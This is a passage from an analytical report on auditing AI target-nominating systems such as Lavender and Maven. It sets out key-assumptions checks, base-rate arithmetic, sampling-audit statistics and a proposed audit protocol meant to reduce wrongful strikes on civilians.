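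Some targets are urgent, since missiles can be moved out of a warehouse overnight, but buildings stay where they are, and much of the reported work was less urgent than the speed of target generation suggests. A senior Israeli intelligence officer said of the 2021 fighting in Gaza that the new systems let the army fight on "with more and more new targets", which sounds more like a growing stock than a series of emergencies. By Abraham's account, the army usually attacked the people Lavender marked when they were at home at night, and used a program called Where's Daddy? to track when they arrived. The time to strike might be brief, but a man's name could be on the list for days beforehand, and reviewers could use those days to check whether he was a fighter.

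Ruzic tells programme managers who fear delay that weeks of testing would hold them up less than the months-long halt that would follow a disaster. This is persuasive when the victims are allies, who can withdraw from joint operations, but weaker when they are foreign civilians. The United States is not known to have suspended Maven after Minab, and the argument gives a commander who expects no halt little reason to accept the testing.

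Some reviews add nothing, and analysts' repeated reviews of the Minab site are the clearest example. If reviewers uphold all 1,500 targets in a month, either the list is excellent or they have stopped examining the files. A commander could find out which by mixing in a few old files that investigators later proved wrong, with the strike orders disabled. If the reviewers approve those too, they need more time per file or different evidence, and until they get it their approval should not count in favour of a strike.

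## How would one check the assumptions of a target-nominating classifier?

A target-nominating classifier is software that scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Even if it has no written rule, it depends on assumptions that a challenger can dispute, such as that the man in the file is the man now carrying the phone. The key assumptions check, which analysts use on written estimates, can also identify these assumptions.

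### The four steps

The CIA's primer on structured analytic techniques sets out the check as follows:

1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises the conclusion can't do without, and work out what conditions or information would undermine them.

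The questions about each premise are much the same as in a staff red team's assumptions review. An hour or two is usually enough to review a paper.

A classifier produces only a list of names, so the team has to write out the conclusion itself. For a hypothetical classifier, the conclusion might be "Everyone who scores 80 or more belongs to the group's armed wing, and our forces may lawfully attack them." Writing it out helps the team see that it contains two claims, one about membership and one about law. The software's makers trained the classifier at most to judge membership.

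The last step shortens the list. The team might have written down that all the group's members live in the territory. If that is false, the software misses some fighters but does not nominate any civilians, so a team looking for wrongful nominations can drop it. These seven remain:

| Assumption | Evidence that would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label means "lawful target" | Labelling instructions that also cover police, rescue workers or former members | The data team and military lawyers |
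| The training examples are correct | Original files that do not support the label | The analysts who handled those cases |
| Proxies such as phone contacts or changes of handset indicate membership | Figures showing that civilians do these things nearly as often as fighters | Signals intelligence staff and phone companies |
| The phone is in that person's hands | A different voice, or a sudden change in contacts | Signals intelligence staff and the person's family |
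| Membership is as common as in the training data | Estimates of the group's strength that imply a different share of the population | Analysts who study the group, and census offices |
| Behaviour has not changed since training | Rising scores among people who are certainly civilians | Staff with current data, and aid agencies |
| The threshold was set for this use | A record that someone chose it for another purpose, or no record at all | The commander's staff and the software's logs |

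The officers who approve nominations have very little of this evidence, so the check needs lawyers and people from the data team and the signals intelligence staff. It takes days or weeks because someone has to collect the figures.

The Israeli military still rejects what Abraham's six officers said about Lavender. In a description last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database". If that is right, no threshold determines who becomes a target. But a database that links people to an armed group still depends on correct entries, informative links and phones that belong to the people listed.

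### What the label covers

Under the IDF's procedure, analysts may designate a person as a target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a label like "Hamas operative" can cover police officers, clerks and rescue workers who worked for that government as well as members of the military wing.

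One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the data scientists training Lavender, said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He thought that a program that learns from their calls and messages will also select other people who communicate like civilians. Another source said that Lavender marked some minors. Operatives are normally over 17, but the army had not made that a condition.

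A loose label also makes any test of the software misleading. In a hypothetical example, reviewers check 1,000 nominated people and confirm 900 as "operatives". If 150 of those 900 are clerks and rescue workers who do not fight, 75 percent of the nominees are lawful targets, although the measured accuracy is 90 percent. In one passage, Abraham says the 90 percent accuracy reported for Lavender refers to "affiliation with Hamas", and in another, to membership of the military wing. Anyone relying on the figure would need to know which of the two the reviewers checked.

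This assumption is the easiest to test. In a few days, a lawyer could read the labelling instructions and look up the jobs of 200 people in the training data, before the software scores anyone.

### Whether the examples are right

A strict label does not help if analysts attached it to the wrong people. The IDF says its tools draw on sources that analysts have already assessed and categorised, and that staff regularly update and verify Lavender's data, but it does not say how. One way to check the labels would be to give a few hundred training examples, with the raw intelligence but without the labels, to analysts who had no part in the original judgments, and count how often they disagree with the original labels.

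The examples can also be correct but unrepresentative of the people the program is meant to find. According to Abraham, Lavender learned from known operatives. A senior officer he calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and that the army wanted the program in order to find them. If these claims are true, the known operatives were probably more senior than the men the program was looking for. A commander may phone dozens of subordinates a week, while a recruit may mostly phone relatives. The program might still have recognised recruits, but its success with commanders would be weak evidence that it could.

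### What the proxies measure

Phone data does not show membership directly, so the software relies on proxies. Abraham's examples, such as shared messaging groups and frequent changes of phone or address, come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book whose author he identifies as the commander of Unit 8200. The book describes a machine much like Lavender without naming it, so the examples show what kind of evidence the commander favoured, not necessarily what Lavender used.

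A proxy is useful to the extent that it is more common among fighters than among civilians. Suppose 3 percent of a population are fighters, and sharing a messaging group with a militant is ten times as common among fighters as among civilians. Someone in such a group has a 24 percent chance of being a fighter. If frequent calls to the same militant are also ten times as common among fighters, and the two facts are independent, the chance rises to 76 percent. But a militant's brother would probably do both because they are family. In that case the calls add no evidence, and the chance is still 24 percent.

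Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled an operative's, and people who shared an operative's name and nickname. The data team could have looked for all of these in advance, for example by comparing the scores of fighters' brothers with those of other men the same age in the same street.

### Whose phone it is

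B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because the suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Another officer said that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, lost them, or gave them to friends or wives. The officers' quick check that a target was male could catch a phone passed to a wife, but not one passed to a son. If they were already listening to the target's voice, they could have compared it with an earlier recording of the suspect, where one existed.

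Attacking a man at home also assumes that the phone leads to the right house and that he is there. Abraham reports that strikes sometimes hit a home when the target was elsewhere, because officers had not verified his location in real time. In an invented example, three assumptions each hold in 90 percent of strikes: the software is right about the man's membership, the phone is his, and he is at home. If the errors are independent, all three hold in only 73 percent of strikes.

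The same belief can cause a different error when an army uses phones to judge where civilians are. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an Israeli tool that tracks mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of parts of northern Gaza. If families in a district have lost their phones or cannot charge them, the district may look emptier than it is.

### How common fighters are

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 residents, software set to the higher threshold detected 80 percent of fighters and wrongly nominated 0.3 percent of civilians. Suppose its makers assumed that 30,000 residents were fighters, but only 10,000 were.

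| | 30,000 fighters | 10,000 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongful nominations | 2,910 | 2,970 |
| All nominations | 26,910 | 10,970 |
| Precision | 89% | 73% |

The software and its two error rates are the same in both columns. Nearly everyone is a civilian in both, so the number of wrongful nominations hardly changes, while the number of correct ones falls by two thirds. Wrongful nominations make up a larger share where fighters are scarcer. If most of the group has left a district of 100,000 people and 300 fighters remain, the software would nominate 240 fighters and 299 civilians.

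The staff can check part of this without investigating anyone. If they expected about 27,000 names and got 11,000, there are probably fewer fighters than they thought, or the software is finding a smaller share of them. But the list could be the expected length even if their assumptions were wrong. With 10,000 fighters and a false positive rate that had risen to 1.9 percent, the software would produce 26,810 names, and only 30 percent of them would be fighters.

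The mix of people in the training data also affects what a score means. Developers often train software on similar numbers of fighters and civilians, because it learns little from data in which fighters are rare. Suppose that half the people in the training data were fighters, and that 85 percent of those who scored 85 were fighters. In a population where only 3 percent are fighters, someone with that score has about a 15 percent chance of being one if the scores aren't adjusted for the difference. An officer who reads "85" as an 85 percent chance would overestimate the probability almost sixfold.

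No one has published what share of Gaza's 2.3 million residents Lavender's developers assumed were militants. The IDF says Hamas has "tens of thousands", which could mean 20,000 or 40,000. Analysts who study Hamas should be able to give a range, and the team can then calculate precision at both ends.

### Whether the war has changed behaviour

Abraham reports that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre said in a 2023 lecture that the army had first used such a machine in the fighting of May 2021. By early 2024, war had displaced almost everyone in Gaza. If a program had learned in a calmer year that fighters often change phones and addresses, hundreds of thousands of displaced civilians would then have matched that pattern.

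Suppose that before a war, 30 percent of fighters and 3 percent of civilians changed handsets within three months. If 3 percent of the population are fighters, someone who recently changed handsets has a 24 percent chance of being a fighter. During the war, the shares rise to 60 percent of fighters and 40 percent of civilians. Someone who recently changed handsets now has only about a 4 percent chance of being a fighter, barely more than the 3 percent for a person chosen at random. If nobody retrains the software, it will keep treating a change of handset as strong evidence.

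The assurance that staff regularly update Lavender's data is therefore weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. An update might record that a family has moved three times since October, but unless someone also corrects what the program infers from a move, the newer records could make it less accurate. Fighters also adapt, and the careful ones leave their phones with relatives once they learn that phones can be used to identify them.

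Staff could test the assumption by tracking the scores of a few thousand known civilians, such as hospital employees. If their average score jumps after an evacuation order, the software is measuring displacement.

### What the threshold was for

According to Abraham, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when the army approved the automatic use of its lists. A threshold that suits a list of leads for analysts to study may be far too low for a list of homes to bomb. Reviewers should therefore ask who set the threshold, for what purpose, and which test results that person had seen.

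Abraham's sources said that officers informally lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. One officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that, looking back, it seemed a serious decision to have made alone. The IDF says its procedures do not allow strikes "on a category basis".

An army could require its software to show the approver's name and the intended use wherever it displays the threshold. Whenever someone wants to change the threshold or the use, the team should write down the new conclusion and repeat the check. Repeating it would probably take much less than a day, because most of the evidence about labels and examples would still be valid.

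### A building whose use has changed

Suppose software nominates a warehouse because a database entry from eight years ago lists it as a rocket depot. The conclusion that the warehouse stores rockets rests partly on the assumption that the entry is still true. At Minab, a stale entry of this kind went uncorrected through several reviews. A building's purpose can change while its roof stays the same, so checking the assumption requires evidence of how people use the building, such as a recent image of the yard on a working day, a business listing or the pattern of deliveries. Imagery agencies hold some of this evidence, and neighbours, local councils and aid groups hold the rest.

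The age of an entry matters more for some buildings than others. If 3 percent of warehouses and 0.2 percent of underground bunkers change use each year, then after eight years 22 percent of the warehouses will have changed use, but less than 2 percent of the bunkers. Staff could estimate these rates from past cases and use them to set how long each type of entry stays valid. After that, an entry would count as unsupported until someone confirmed it.

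The IDF says that analysts who examine Gospel's suggestions also consider other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". That condition is a weakness for old entries, for which the procedure should require at least one recent source from outside the record.

### Assumptions that nobody lists

A key assumptions check can test only the assumptions someone thinks of. At the CIA's three meetings on the Belgrade target, nobody thought to ask how the officer had found the building. Artner and colleagues found that some intelligence papers that used structured techniques still left key assumptions unclear, so practice with these techniques does not guarantee that analysts will notice unstated assumptions. The team should include people who know different things, such as a phone company engineer and someone who has lived in the territory, although an army at war may find it hard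 to recruit and trust the latter.

Deep learning, in which software learns which features to look for, makes the problem worse. In *The Human-Machine Team*, the commander of Unit 8200 writes that people choose the features at first and that the machine later finds its own. He mentions "hundreds and thousands" of them. The model may depend on a combination nobody has named, such as short calls before dawn and a phone that is silent until noon, which might describe either a man who launches rockets or a baker.

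A team can sometimes detect a hidden assumption from its effects. Suppose the team scores 2,000 hospital employees with software that is supposed to nominate 0.3 percent of civilians. About six should score above the threshold. If 60 do, the software is relying on something that hospital staff have in common with fighters, even if nobody can say what it is. The team can repeat the test with bakers, taxi drivers and aid workers, but it can only test the groups it thinks of.

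Little has been published on documenting military classifiers. Civilian developers often issue a "model card", a short document describing a model's training data, its purpose and where it performs badly. No armed force appears to have published one for software that rates people as possible targets. The IDF's description of Lavender, the fullest official one, covers the duties of analysts and commanders but not the training data, the features or any error rate. An army has good reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew the features could avoid displaying them.

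An army could write the document for its own staff and still keep it secret. In 2025 Ruzic proposed red teams with the power to block a targeting model, and they would need such a document to know which assumptions to challenge. The data team could fill in the seven assumptions in the table, with the evidence for each and the date it was last checked, and a commander could refuse to use the software while any entry was blank. If the team had chosen the label and the threshold deliberately, it could complete those two entries in an afternoon.

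## What can a sampling audit of a target list prove?

In a sampling audit, people check a random part of a target list to estimate how often the whole list is wrong. An army could check all seven assumptions behind its software and still not know this error rate. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army began to rely on Lavender after an audit of this kind.

### The reported check of Lavender

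Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had nominated, and found that the program had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then approved automatic use of the lists and told officers in effect to treat a nomination as an order.

The result also affected how officers thought about individual cases. One of them told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically", so an officer who was unsure about a particular man could go ahead because the list as a whole was good enough. The senior officer B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can impair judgment, but the fairer comparison is between the statistical method and an analyst who has time to read the file.

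The Israeli military's reply, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), does not mention the accuracy check. The military says analysts must examine every target independently. If they did, it could calculate the share of all the people Lavender linked to an armed group whom analysts then refused to designate as targets, which would be better than a sample. It is not known to have published that share.

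### What 270 correct out of 300 would mean

Suppose the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct nominations. The best estimate is then that 90 percent of the whole list is correct, but another random 300 could easily have contained 24 or 36 mistakes instead of 30. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 86 to 93 percent. If the army drew many samples of 300 and calculated such an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share of correct nominations.

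On Lavender's reported list of 37,000 names, the interval means that roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people were there by mistake. "Several hundred" could also mean a smaller or larger sample:

| People checked, 90% of them correct | 95% interval | Wrongly listed among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 2,400 to 5,500 |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 2,600 to 5,100 |
| 900 | 88% to 92% | 3,000 to 4,500 |

A random sample of 300 names gives almost as narrow a confidence interval for a list of 370,000 people as for one of 37,000, so an army can't argue that its list is too long to audit.

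But the audit estimates how many people are on the list by mistake without identifying most of them. The staff could remove the 30 mistakes they had found, but about 3,700 others would remain, with nothing to distinguish them. The result can help a commander decide whether to use the software at all. It gives much weaker support for bombing a particular man's house, because 90 percent is an average, and a man whose rating barely reached the threshold is less likely to be a fighter than one near the top.

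The share of wrong names also does not measure how many civilians will die. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the first weeks of the war. The Israeli military says it assesses every strike individually. If the sources are right, strikes on a list with no wrong names could still have killed many civilians.

### Where the interval misleads

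The interval accounts only for chance in who was sampled, and assumes that the checkers were right about all 300 people. If they miss 30 percent of the errors, a list with a true error rate of 14 percent will appear to have a rate of about 10 percent. Correcting for this raises the estimate of people wrongly listed, out of 37,000, from 3,700 to about 5,300. A larger sample doesn't fix the problem. With 3,000 checks, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 11 percent and still exclude the true rate of 14 percent.

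A good overall result can also hide a bad one for a particular group. Suppose 30 of the 300 people are taxi drivers, and three of those nominations are wrong. That is 10 percent, the same as in the whole sample, but with so few drivers the true rate could be from 3 to 26 percent. If the full list contains 2,000 taxi drivers, that range means between 60 and 520 are there by mistake. To learn as much about taxi drivers as about the whole list, the staff would have to check about 300 of them.

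If the staff check 300 people and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 370 people out of 37,000. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks without a mistake.

Finally, the result applies only to the list the staff sampled. In the earlier example of a territory with a million residents, lowering the threshold lengthened the list from 26,910 names to 36,700 and cut its precision from 89 to 74 percent. An audit of the shorter list would have been right about that list, but officers might have kept quoting its result for the longer one. Abraham's sources do not mention a second sample after officers lowered Lavender's threshold.

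A second sample need not be large. If the staff had checked 50 of the added names and found 16 fighters, the interval for the share of fighters would have been 21 to 46 percent. Even that wide interval would have shown that the added names included a far smaller share of fighters than the original ones.

Moving a model to a new place has the same effect as changing its threshold. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, image recognition models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, describe a similar problem in Ukraine, where the algorithms could not at first handle snow or tanks. American staff had them retrained overnight. That was sensible, but each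 retrained model was new, so no earlier audit covered it.

### Who decides whether a nomination was right

An audit can count mistakes only after someone defines what a mistake is. It is not publicly known who checked the Lavender sample, what evidence they used, or whether they saw each person's rating first. Officers from the same units had reason to want a good result because their superiors were pressing them for more targets.

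The evidence checkers use matters more than the number of checkers. If a suspect has given his phone away, a checker who reads the same phone records as the software will also attribute the new user's calls to the suspect. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four of the digital tools Israel uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Checkers who consult such a tool would repeat its errors and record them as correct nominations. They need at least one source the software did not use, such as a recording of the man's voice, an employer's records or an informant who has met him.

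Checkers who know the rating also tend to find reasons for it. In a file marked 92 out of 100, an unexplained night-time journey looks like a trip to a rocket launcher, but without the rating it might look like a commute to a night shift. Approvals during normal work are even weaker evidence. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An army that counted those clicks as confirmations would record close to 100 percent accuracy.

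Some cases will remain unclear, and the rule for counting them can affect the result more than sampling error does. For example, checkers might confirm 240 of 300 people as fighters, find that 20 are civilians and be unable to decide about 40. The share of civilians would then be about 7% if the undecided cases count as fighters and 20% if they count as civilians.

- If they leave out the unclear cases, precision is 92 percent.
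- If they count them as correct, it is 93 percent.
- If they count them as wrong, it is 80 percent.

The third figure is the right one for a target list because the law presumes that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt.

A strike destroys much of the evidence. The target is dead, his phone is under the rubble, and the relatives who could have explained that he was a nurse may be dead too. An audit of past strikes would therefore leave more cases unclear than an audit done beforehand, and it would probably accept more of the mistakes where the military has recorded the dead as fighters. Some evidence turns up later, though, such as the armed group's own payroll.

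The Israeli military points out that commanders judge the proportionality of a strike on the information they have beforehand, not on its results. That is the correct standard for judging a commander, but an audit of software needs hindsight because its purpose is to find out how often a nomination that looked reasonable was wrong.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Identifications of tanks are easier to audit than identifications of militants, because testers can use photographs of objects they already know to be tanks. Even so, the published figures for Maven's image recognition are hard to compare.

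The Pentagon first sent Project Maven's software to the Middle East in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that, one week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia.

Both could be true if the testers counted different things. As Manson explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the early software examined each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. Suppose the only truck in a video is in view for 100 frames and the software labels it in 60. It has found every truck, but in only 60 percent of the frames. If it also labels two boulders as trucks, only a third of its labelled objects are trucks. "Accuracy" could refer to any of these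 measures.

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, which repeated the figures in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, and Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. An account carried by Nordot gives the same percentages, but only for recognising a tank, and puts Maven's rate in snow at 30 percent. The analysts worked with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

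Experienced people got about one object in six wrong, and an audit would rely on people like them as checkers. It would therefore need several checkers per image, or images whose content somebody had confirmed on the ground.

Software's confidence scores cannot replace an audit either. Military Times also describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program from 2021, separate from Maven, that was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. A general blamed the training data.

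All these figures describe old versions of the software, and officials have since made larger claims while giving fewer figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, says on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that work on the models has improved their accuracy "to meet or exceed" human performance. That would be a great improvement on 60 percent, but the agency does not describe the test. It has started a pilot programme to accredit such models, which could produce results that can be compared if the agency publishes them.

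In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the time between an object appearing and Maven detecting it had fallen by 80 percent. He gave no accuracy figure, but said analysts always look for corroboration before they are sure they have identified an enemy.

Accurate recognition would not guarantee an accurate target list. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the recognition software from the Maven Smart System, which also draws on many other sources. An auditor who checked only the recognition software would learn nothing about old database entries like the one for the Minab school. CSIS also claims that the platform speeds up decisions without losing rigour, but it gives figures only for the speed.

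### How drugmakers test for fatal errors

Manufacturers of injectable medicines face a comparable problem. A contaminated vial can kill a patient, and testing a vial for microbes uses it up. The standard sterility test covers only about 20 vials from a large batch. If all 20 are clean, as many as 14 percent of the batch could still be contaminated, so regulators do not accept the test as sufficient on its own.

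Manufacturers therefore also test the production line by filling thousands of vials with nutrient broth instead of medicine, using the normal equipment and staff, and checking whether anything grows. If nothing grows in 5,000 vials, the contamination rate is probably below 0.06 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends repeating the test about twice a year on each line and again after significant changes. It expects manufacturers to investigate even one contaminated vial.

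Armed forces could copy several of these habits. Drugmakers run the broth test before any patient is at risk, and an army could likewise run its software on people whose status it already knows before attacking anyone. Drugmakers also look for the cause of even one failure, whereas the officers Abraham interviewed accepted mistakes as part of an expected percentage. The comparison is weaker on ground truth, because no test shows that a man belongs to an armed group as clearly as a vial shows microbial growth. An army at war will also find it harder to discard a target list than a company would to discard a batch.

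### A protocol for auditing a target list

An army could run the following audit before it uses a list for the first time, when there are no strikes to delay.

1. **Fix the list.** The data team saves the list and records the software version, the threshold and the definition of a target. The reviewers must test the claim "this person is a lawful target", not "this person has links to the group".
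2. **Draw names at random.** Someone outside the nominating staff uses a random number generator to pick at least 300 names. Nobody may replace a difficult file with an easier one.
3. **Divide the list into strata,** meaning parts that may have different error rates, such as high scores and scores just above the threshold. The army draws 300 names from each part that it wants to judge separately.
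4. **Review the files blind.** Two analysts examine each file separately, without the score, and use evidence the software did not have. The organisers mix in 100 files of confirmed civilians who once looked suspicious, so that they can measure how often the reviewers miss a mistake.
5. **Count unresolved cases as wrong,** and report their number separately.
6. **Apply a stopping rule.** Before the review starts, the commander states in writing the highest error rate that would be acceptable. If the sample does not show that the rate is below this limit, the army does not use the list.
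7. **Repeat the audit** after any change to the threshold, the training data or the definition of a target, after a mass evacuation, and otherwise on a fixed schedule, such as monthly.
8. **Publish the results,** including those of audits that the list failed.

An example with invented numbers shows why strata are useful:

| Part of the list | Names | Sample | Errors found | Estimated wrong names |
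|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 8,000 | 300 | 15 (5%) | 400 |
| Scores just above the threshold | 2,000 | 300 | 105 (35%) | 700 |

The whole list has 1,100 errors in 10,000 names, an error rate of 11 percent. A single random sample of 300 would probably have given about the same rate without revealing that a fifth of the list accounts for most of the errors. If the commander raises the threshold to drop that fifth, the error rate falls to 5 percent. The army can also sample people just below the threshold to look for missed threats. Threats are too rare in the rest of the population for 300 random checks to find many.

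Suppose the commander sets the limit at 5 percent. With seven errors in a sample of 300, the interval for the error rate reaches up to 4.7 percent, and the list passes. With eight it reaches 5.2 percent, so the list fails and the reviewers can stop at the eighth error. They will find that error after about 80 files if the true error rate is 10 percent. If the first 80 files look good, they should still review the rest, since that may be luck. Reviewers who missed 30 percent of the planted civilians should treat seven errors as ten, and the list fails. By this rule, a sample with 30 errors, like the one assumed for Lavender, would pass only if the commander had set the limit at about 14 percent in advance.

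The audit is feasible. At four hours per file, having two analysts read each of 400 files would take 3,200 hours in total, or a week's work for 80 people. Having one analyst read all 37,000 files would take 148,000 hours.

Later audits have to take place while the strikes are going on. The reviewers should save images and recordings for the sampled names on the day the sample is drawn, before a strike can destroy the evidence. They should also be able to remove anyone they find to be a civilian from the list immediately.

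Armies will resist the last step most, but publishing the sample size, the number of errors and the reviewers' own miss rate would not tell an enemy which behaviour the software looks for. If a government still considers this too sensitive, it could give the results to legislators and an independent auditor. Manson told Hendrix that the military would also have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. People had suggested to her that systems like Maven could make this easier, because they tag every piece of data. Failed audits need to be on the record because a list with a true error rate of exactly 5 percent would pass the audit described here by chance about once in 60 attempts. An army that could repeat the test in private might keep drawing samples until one passed.
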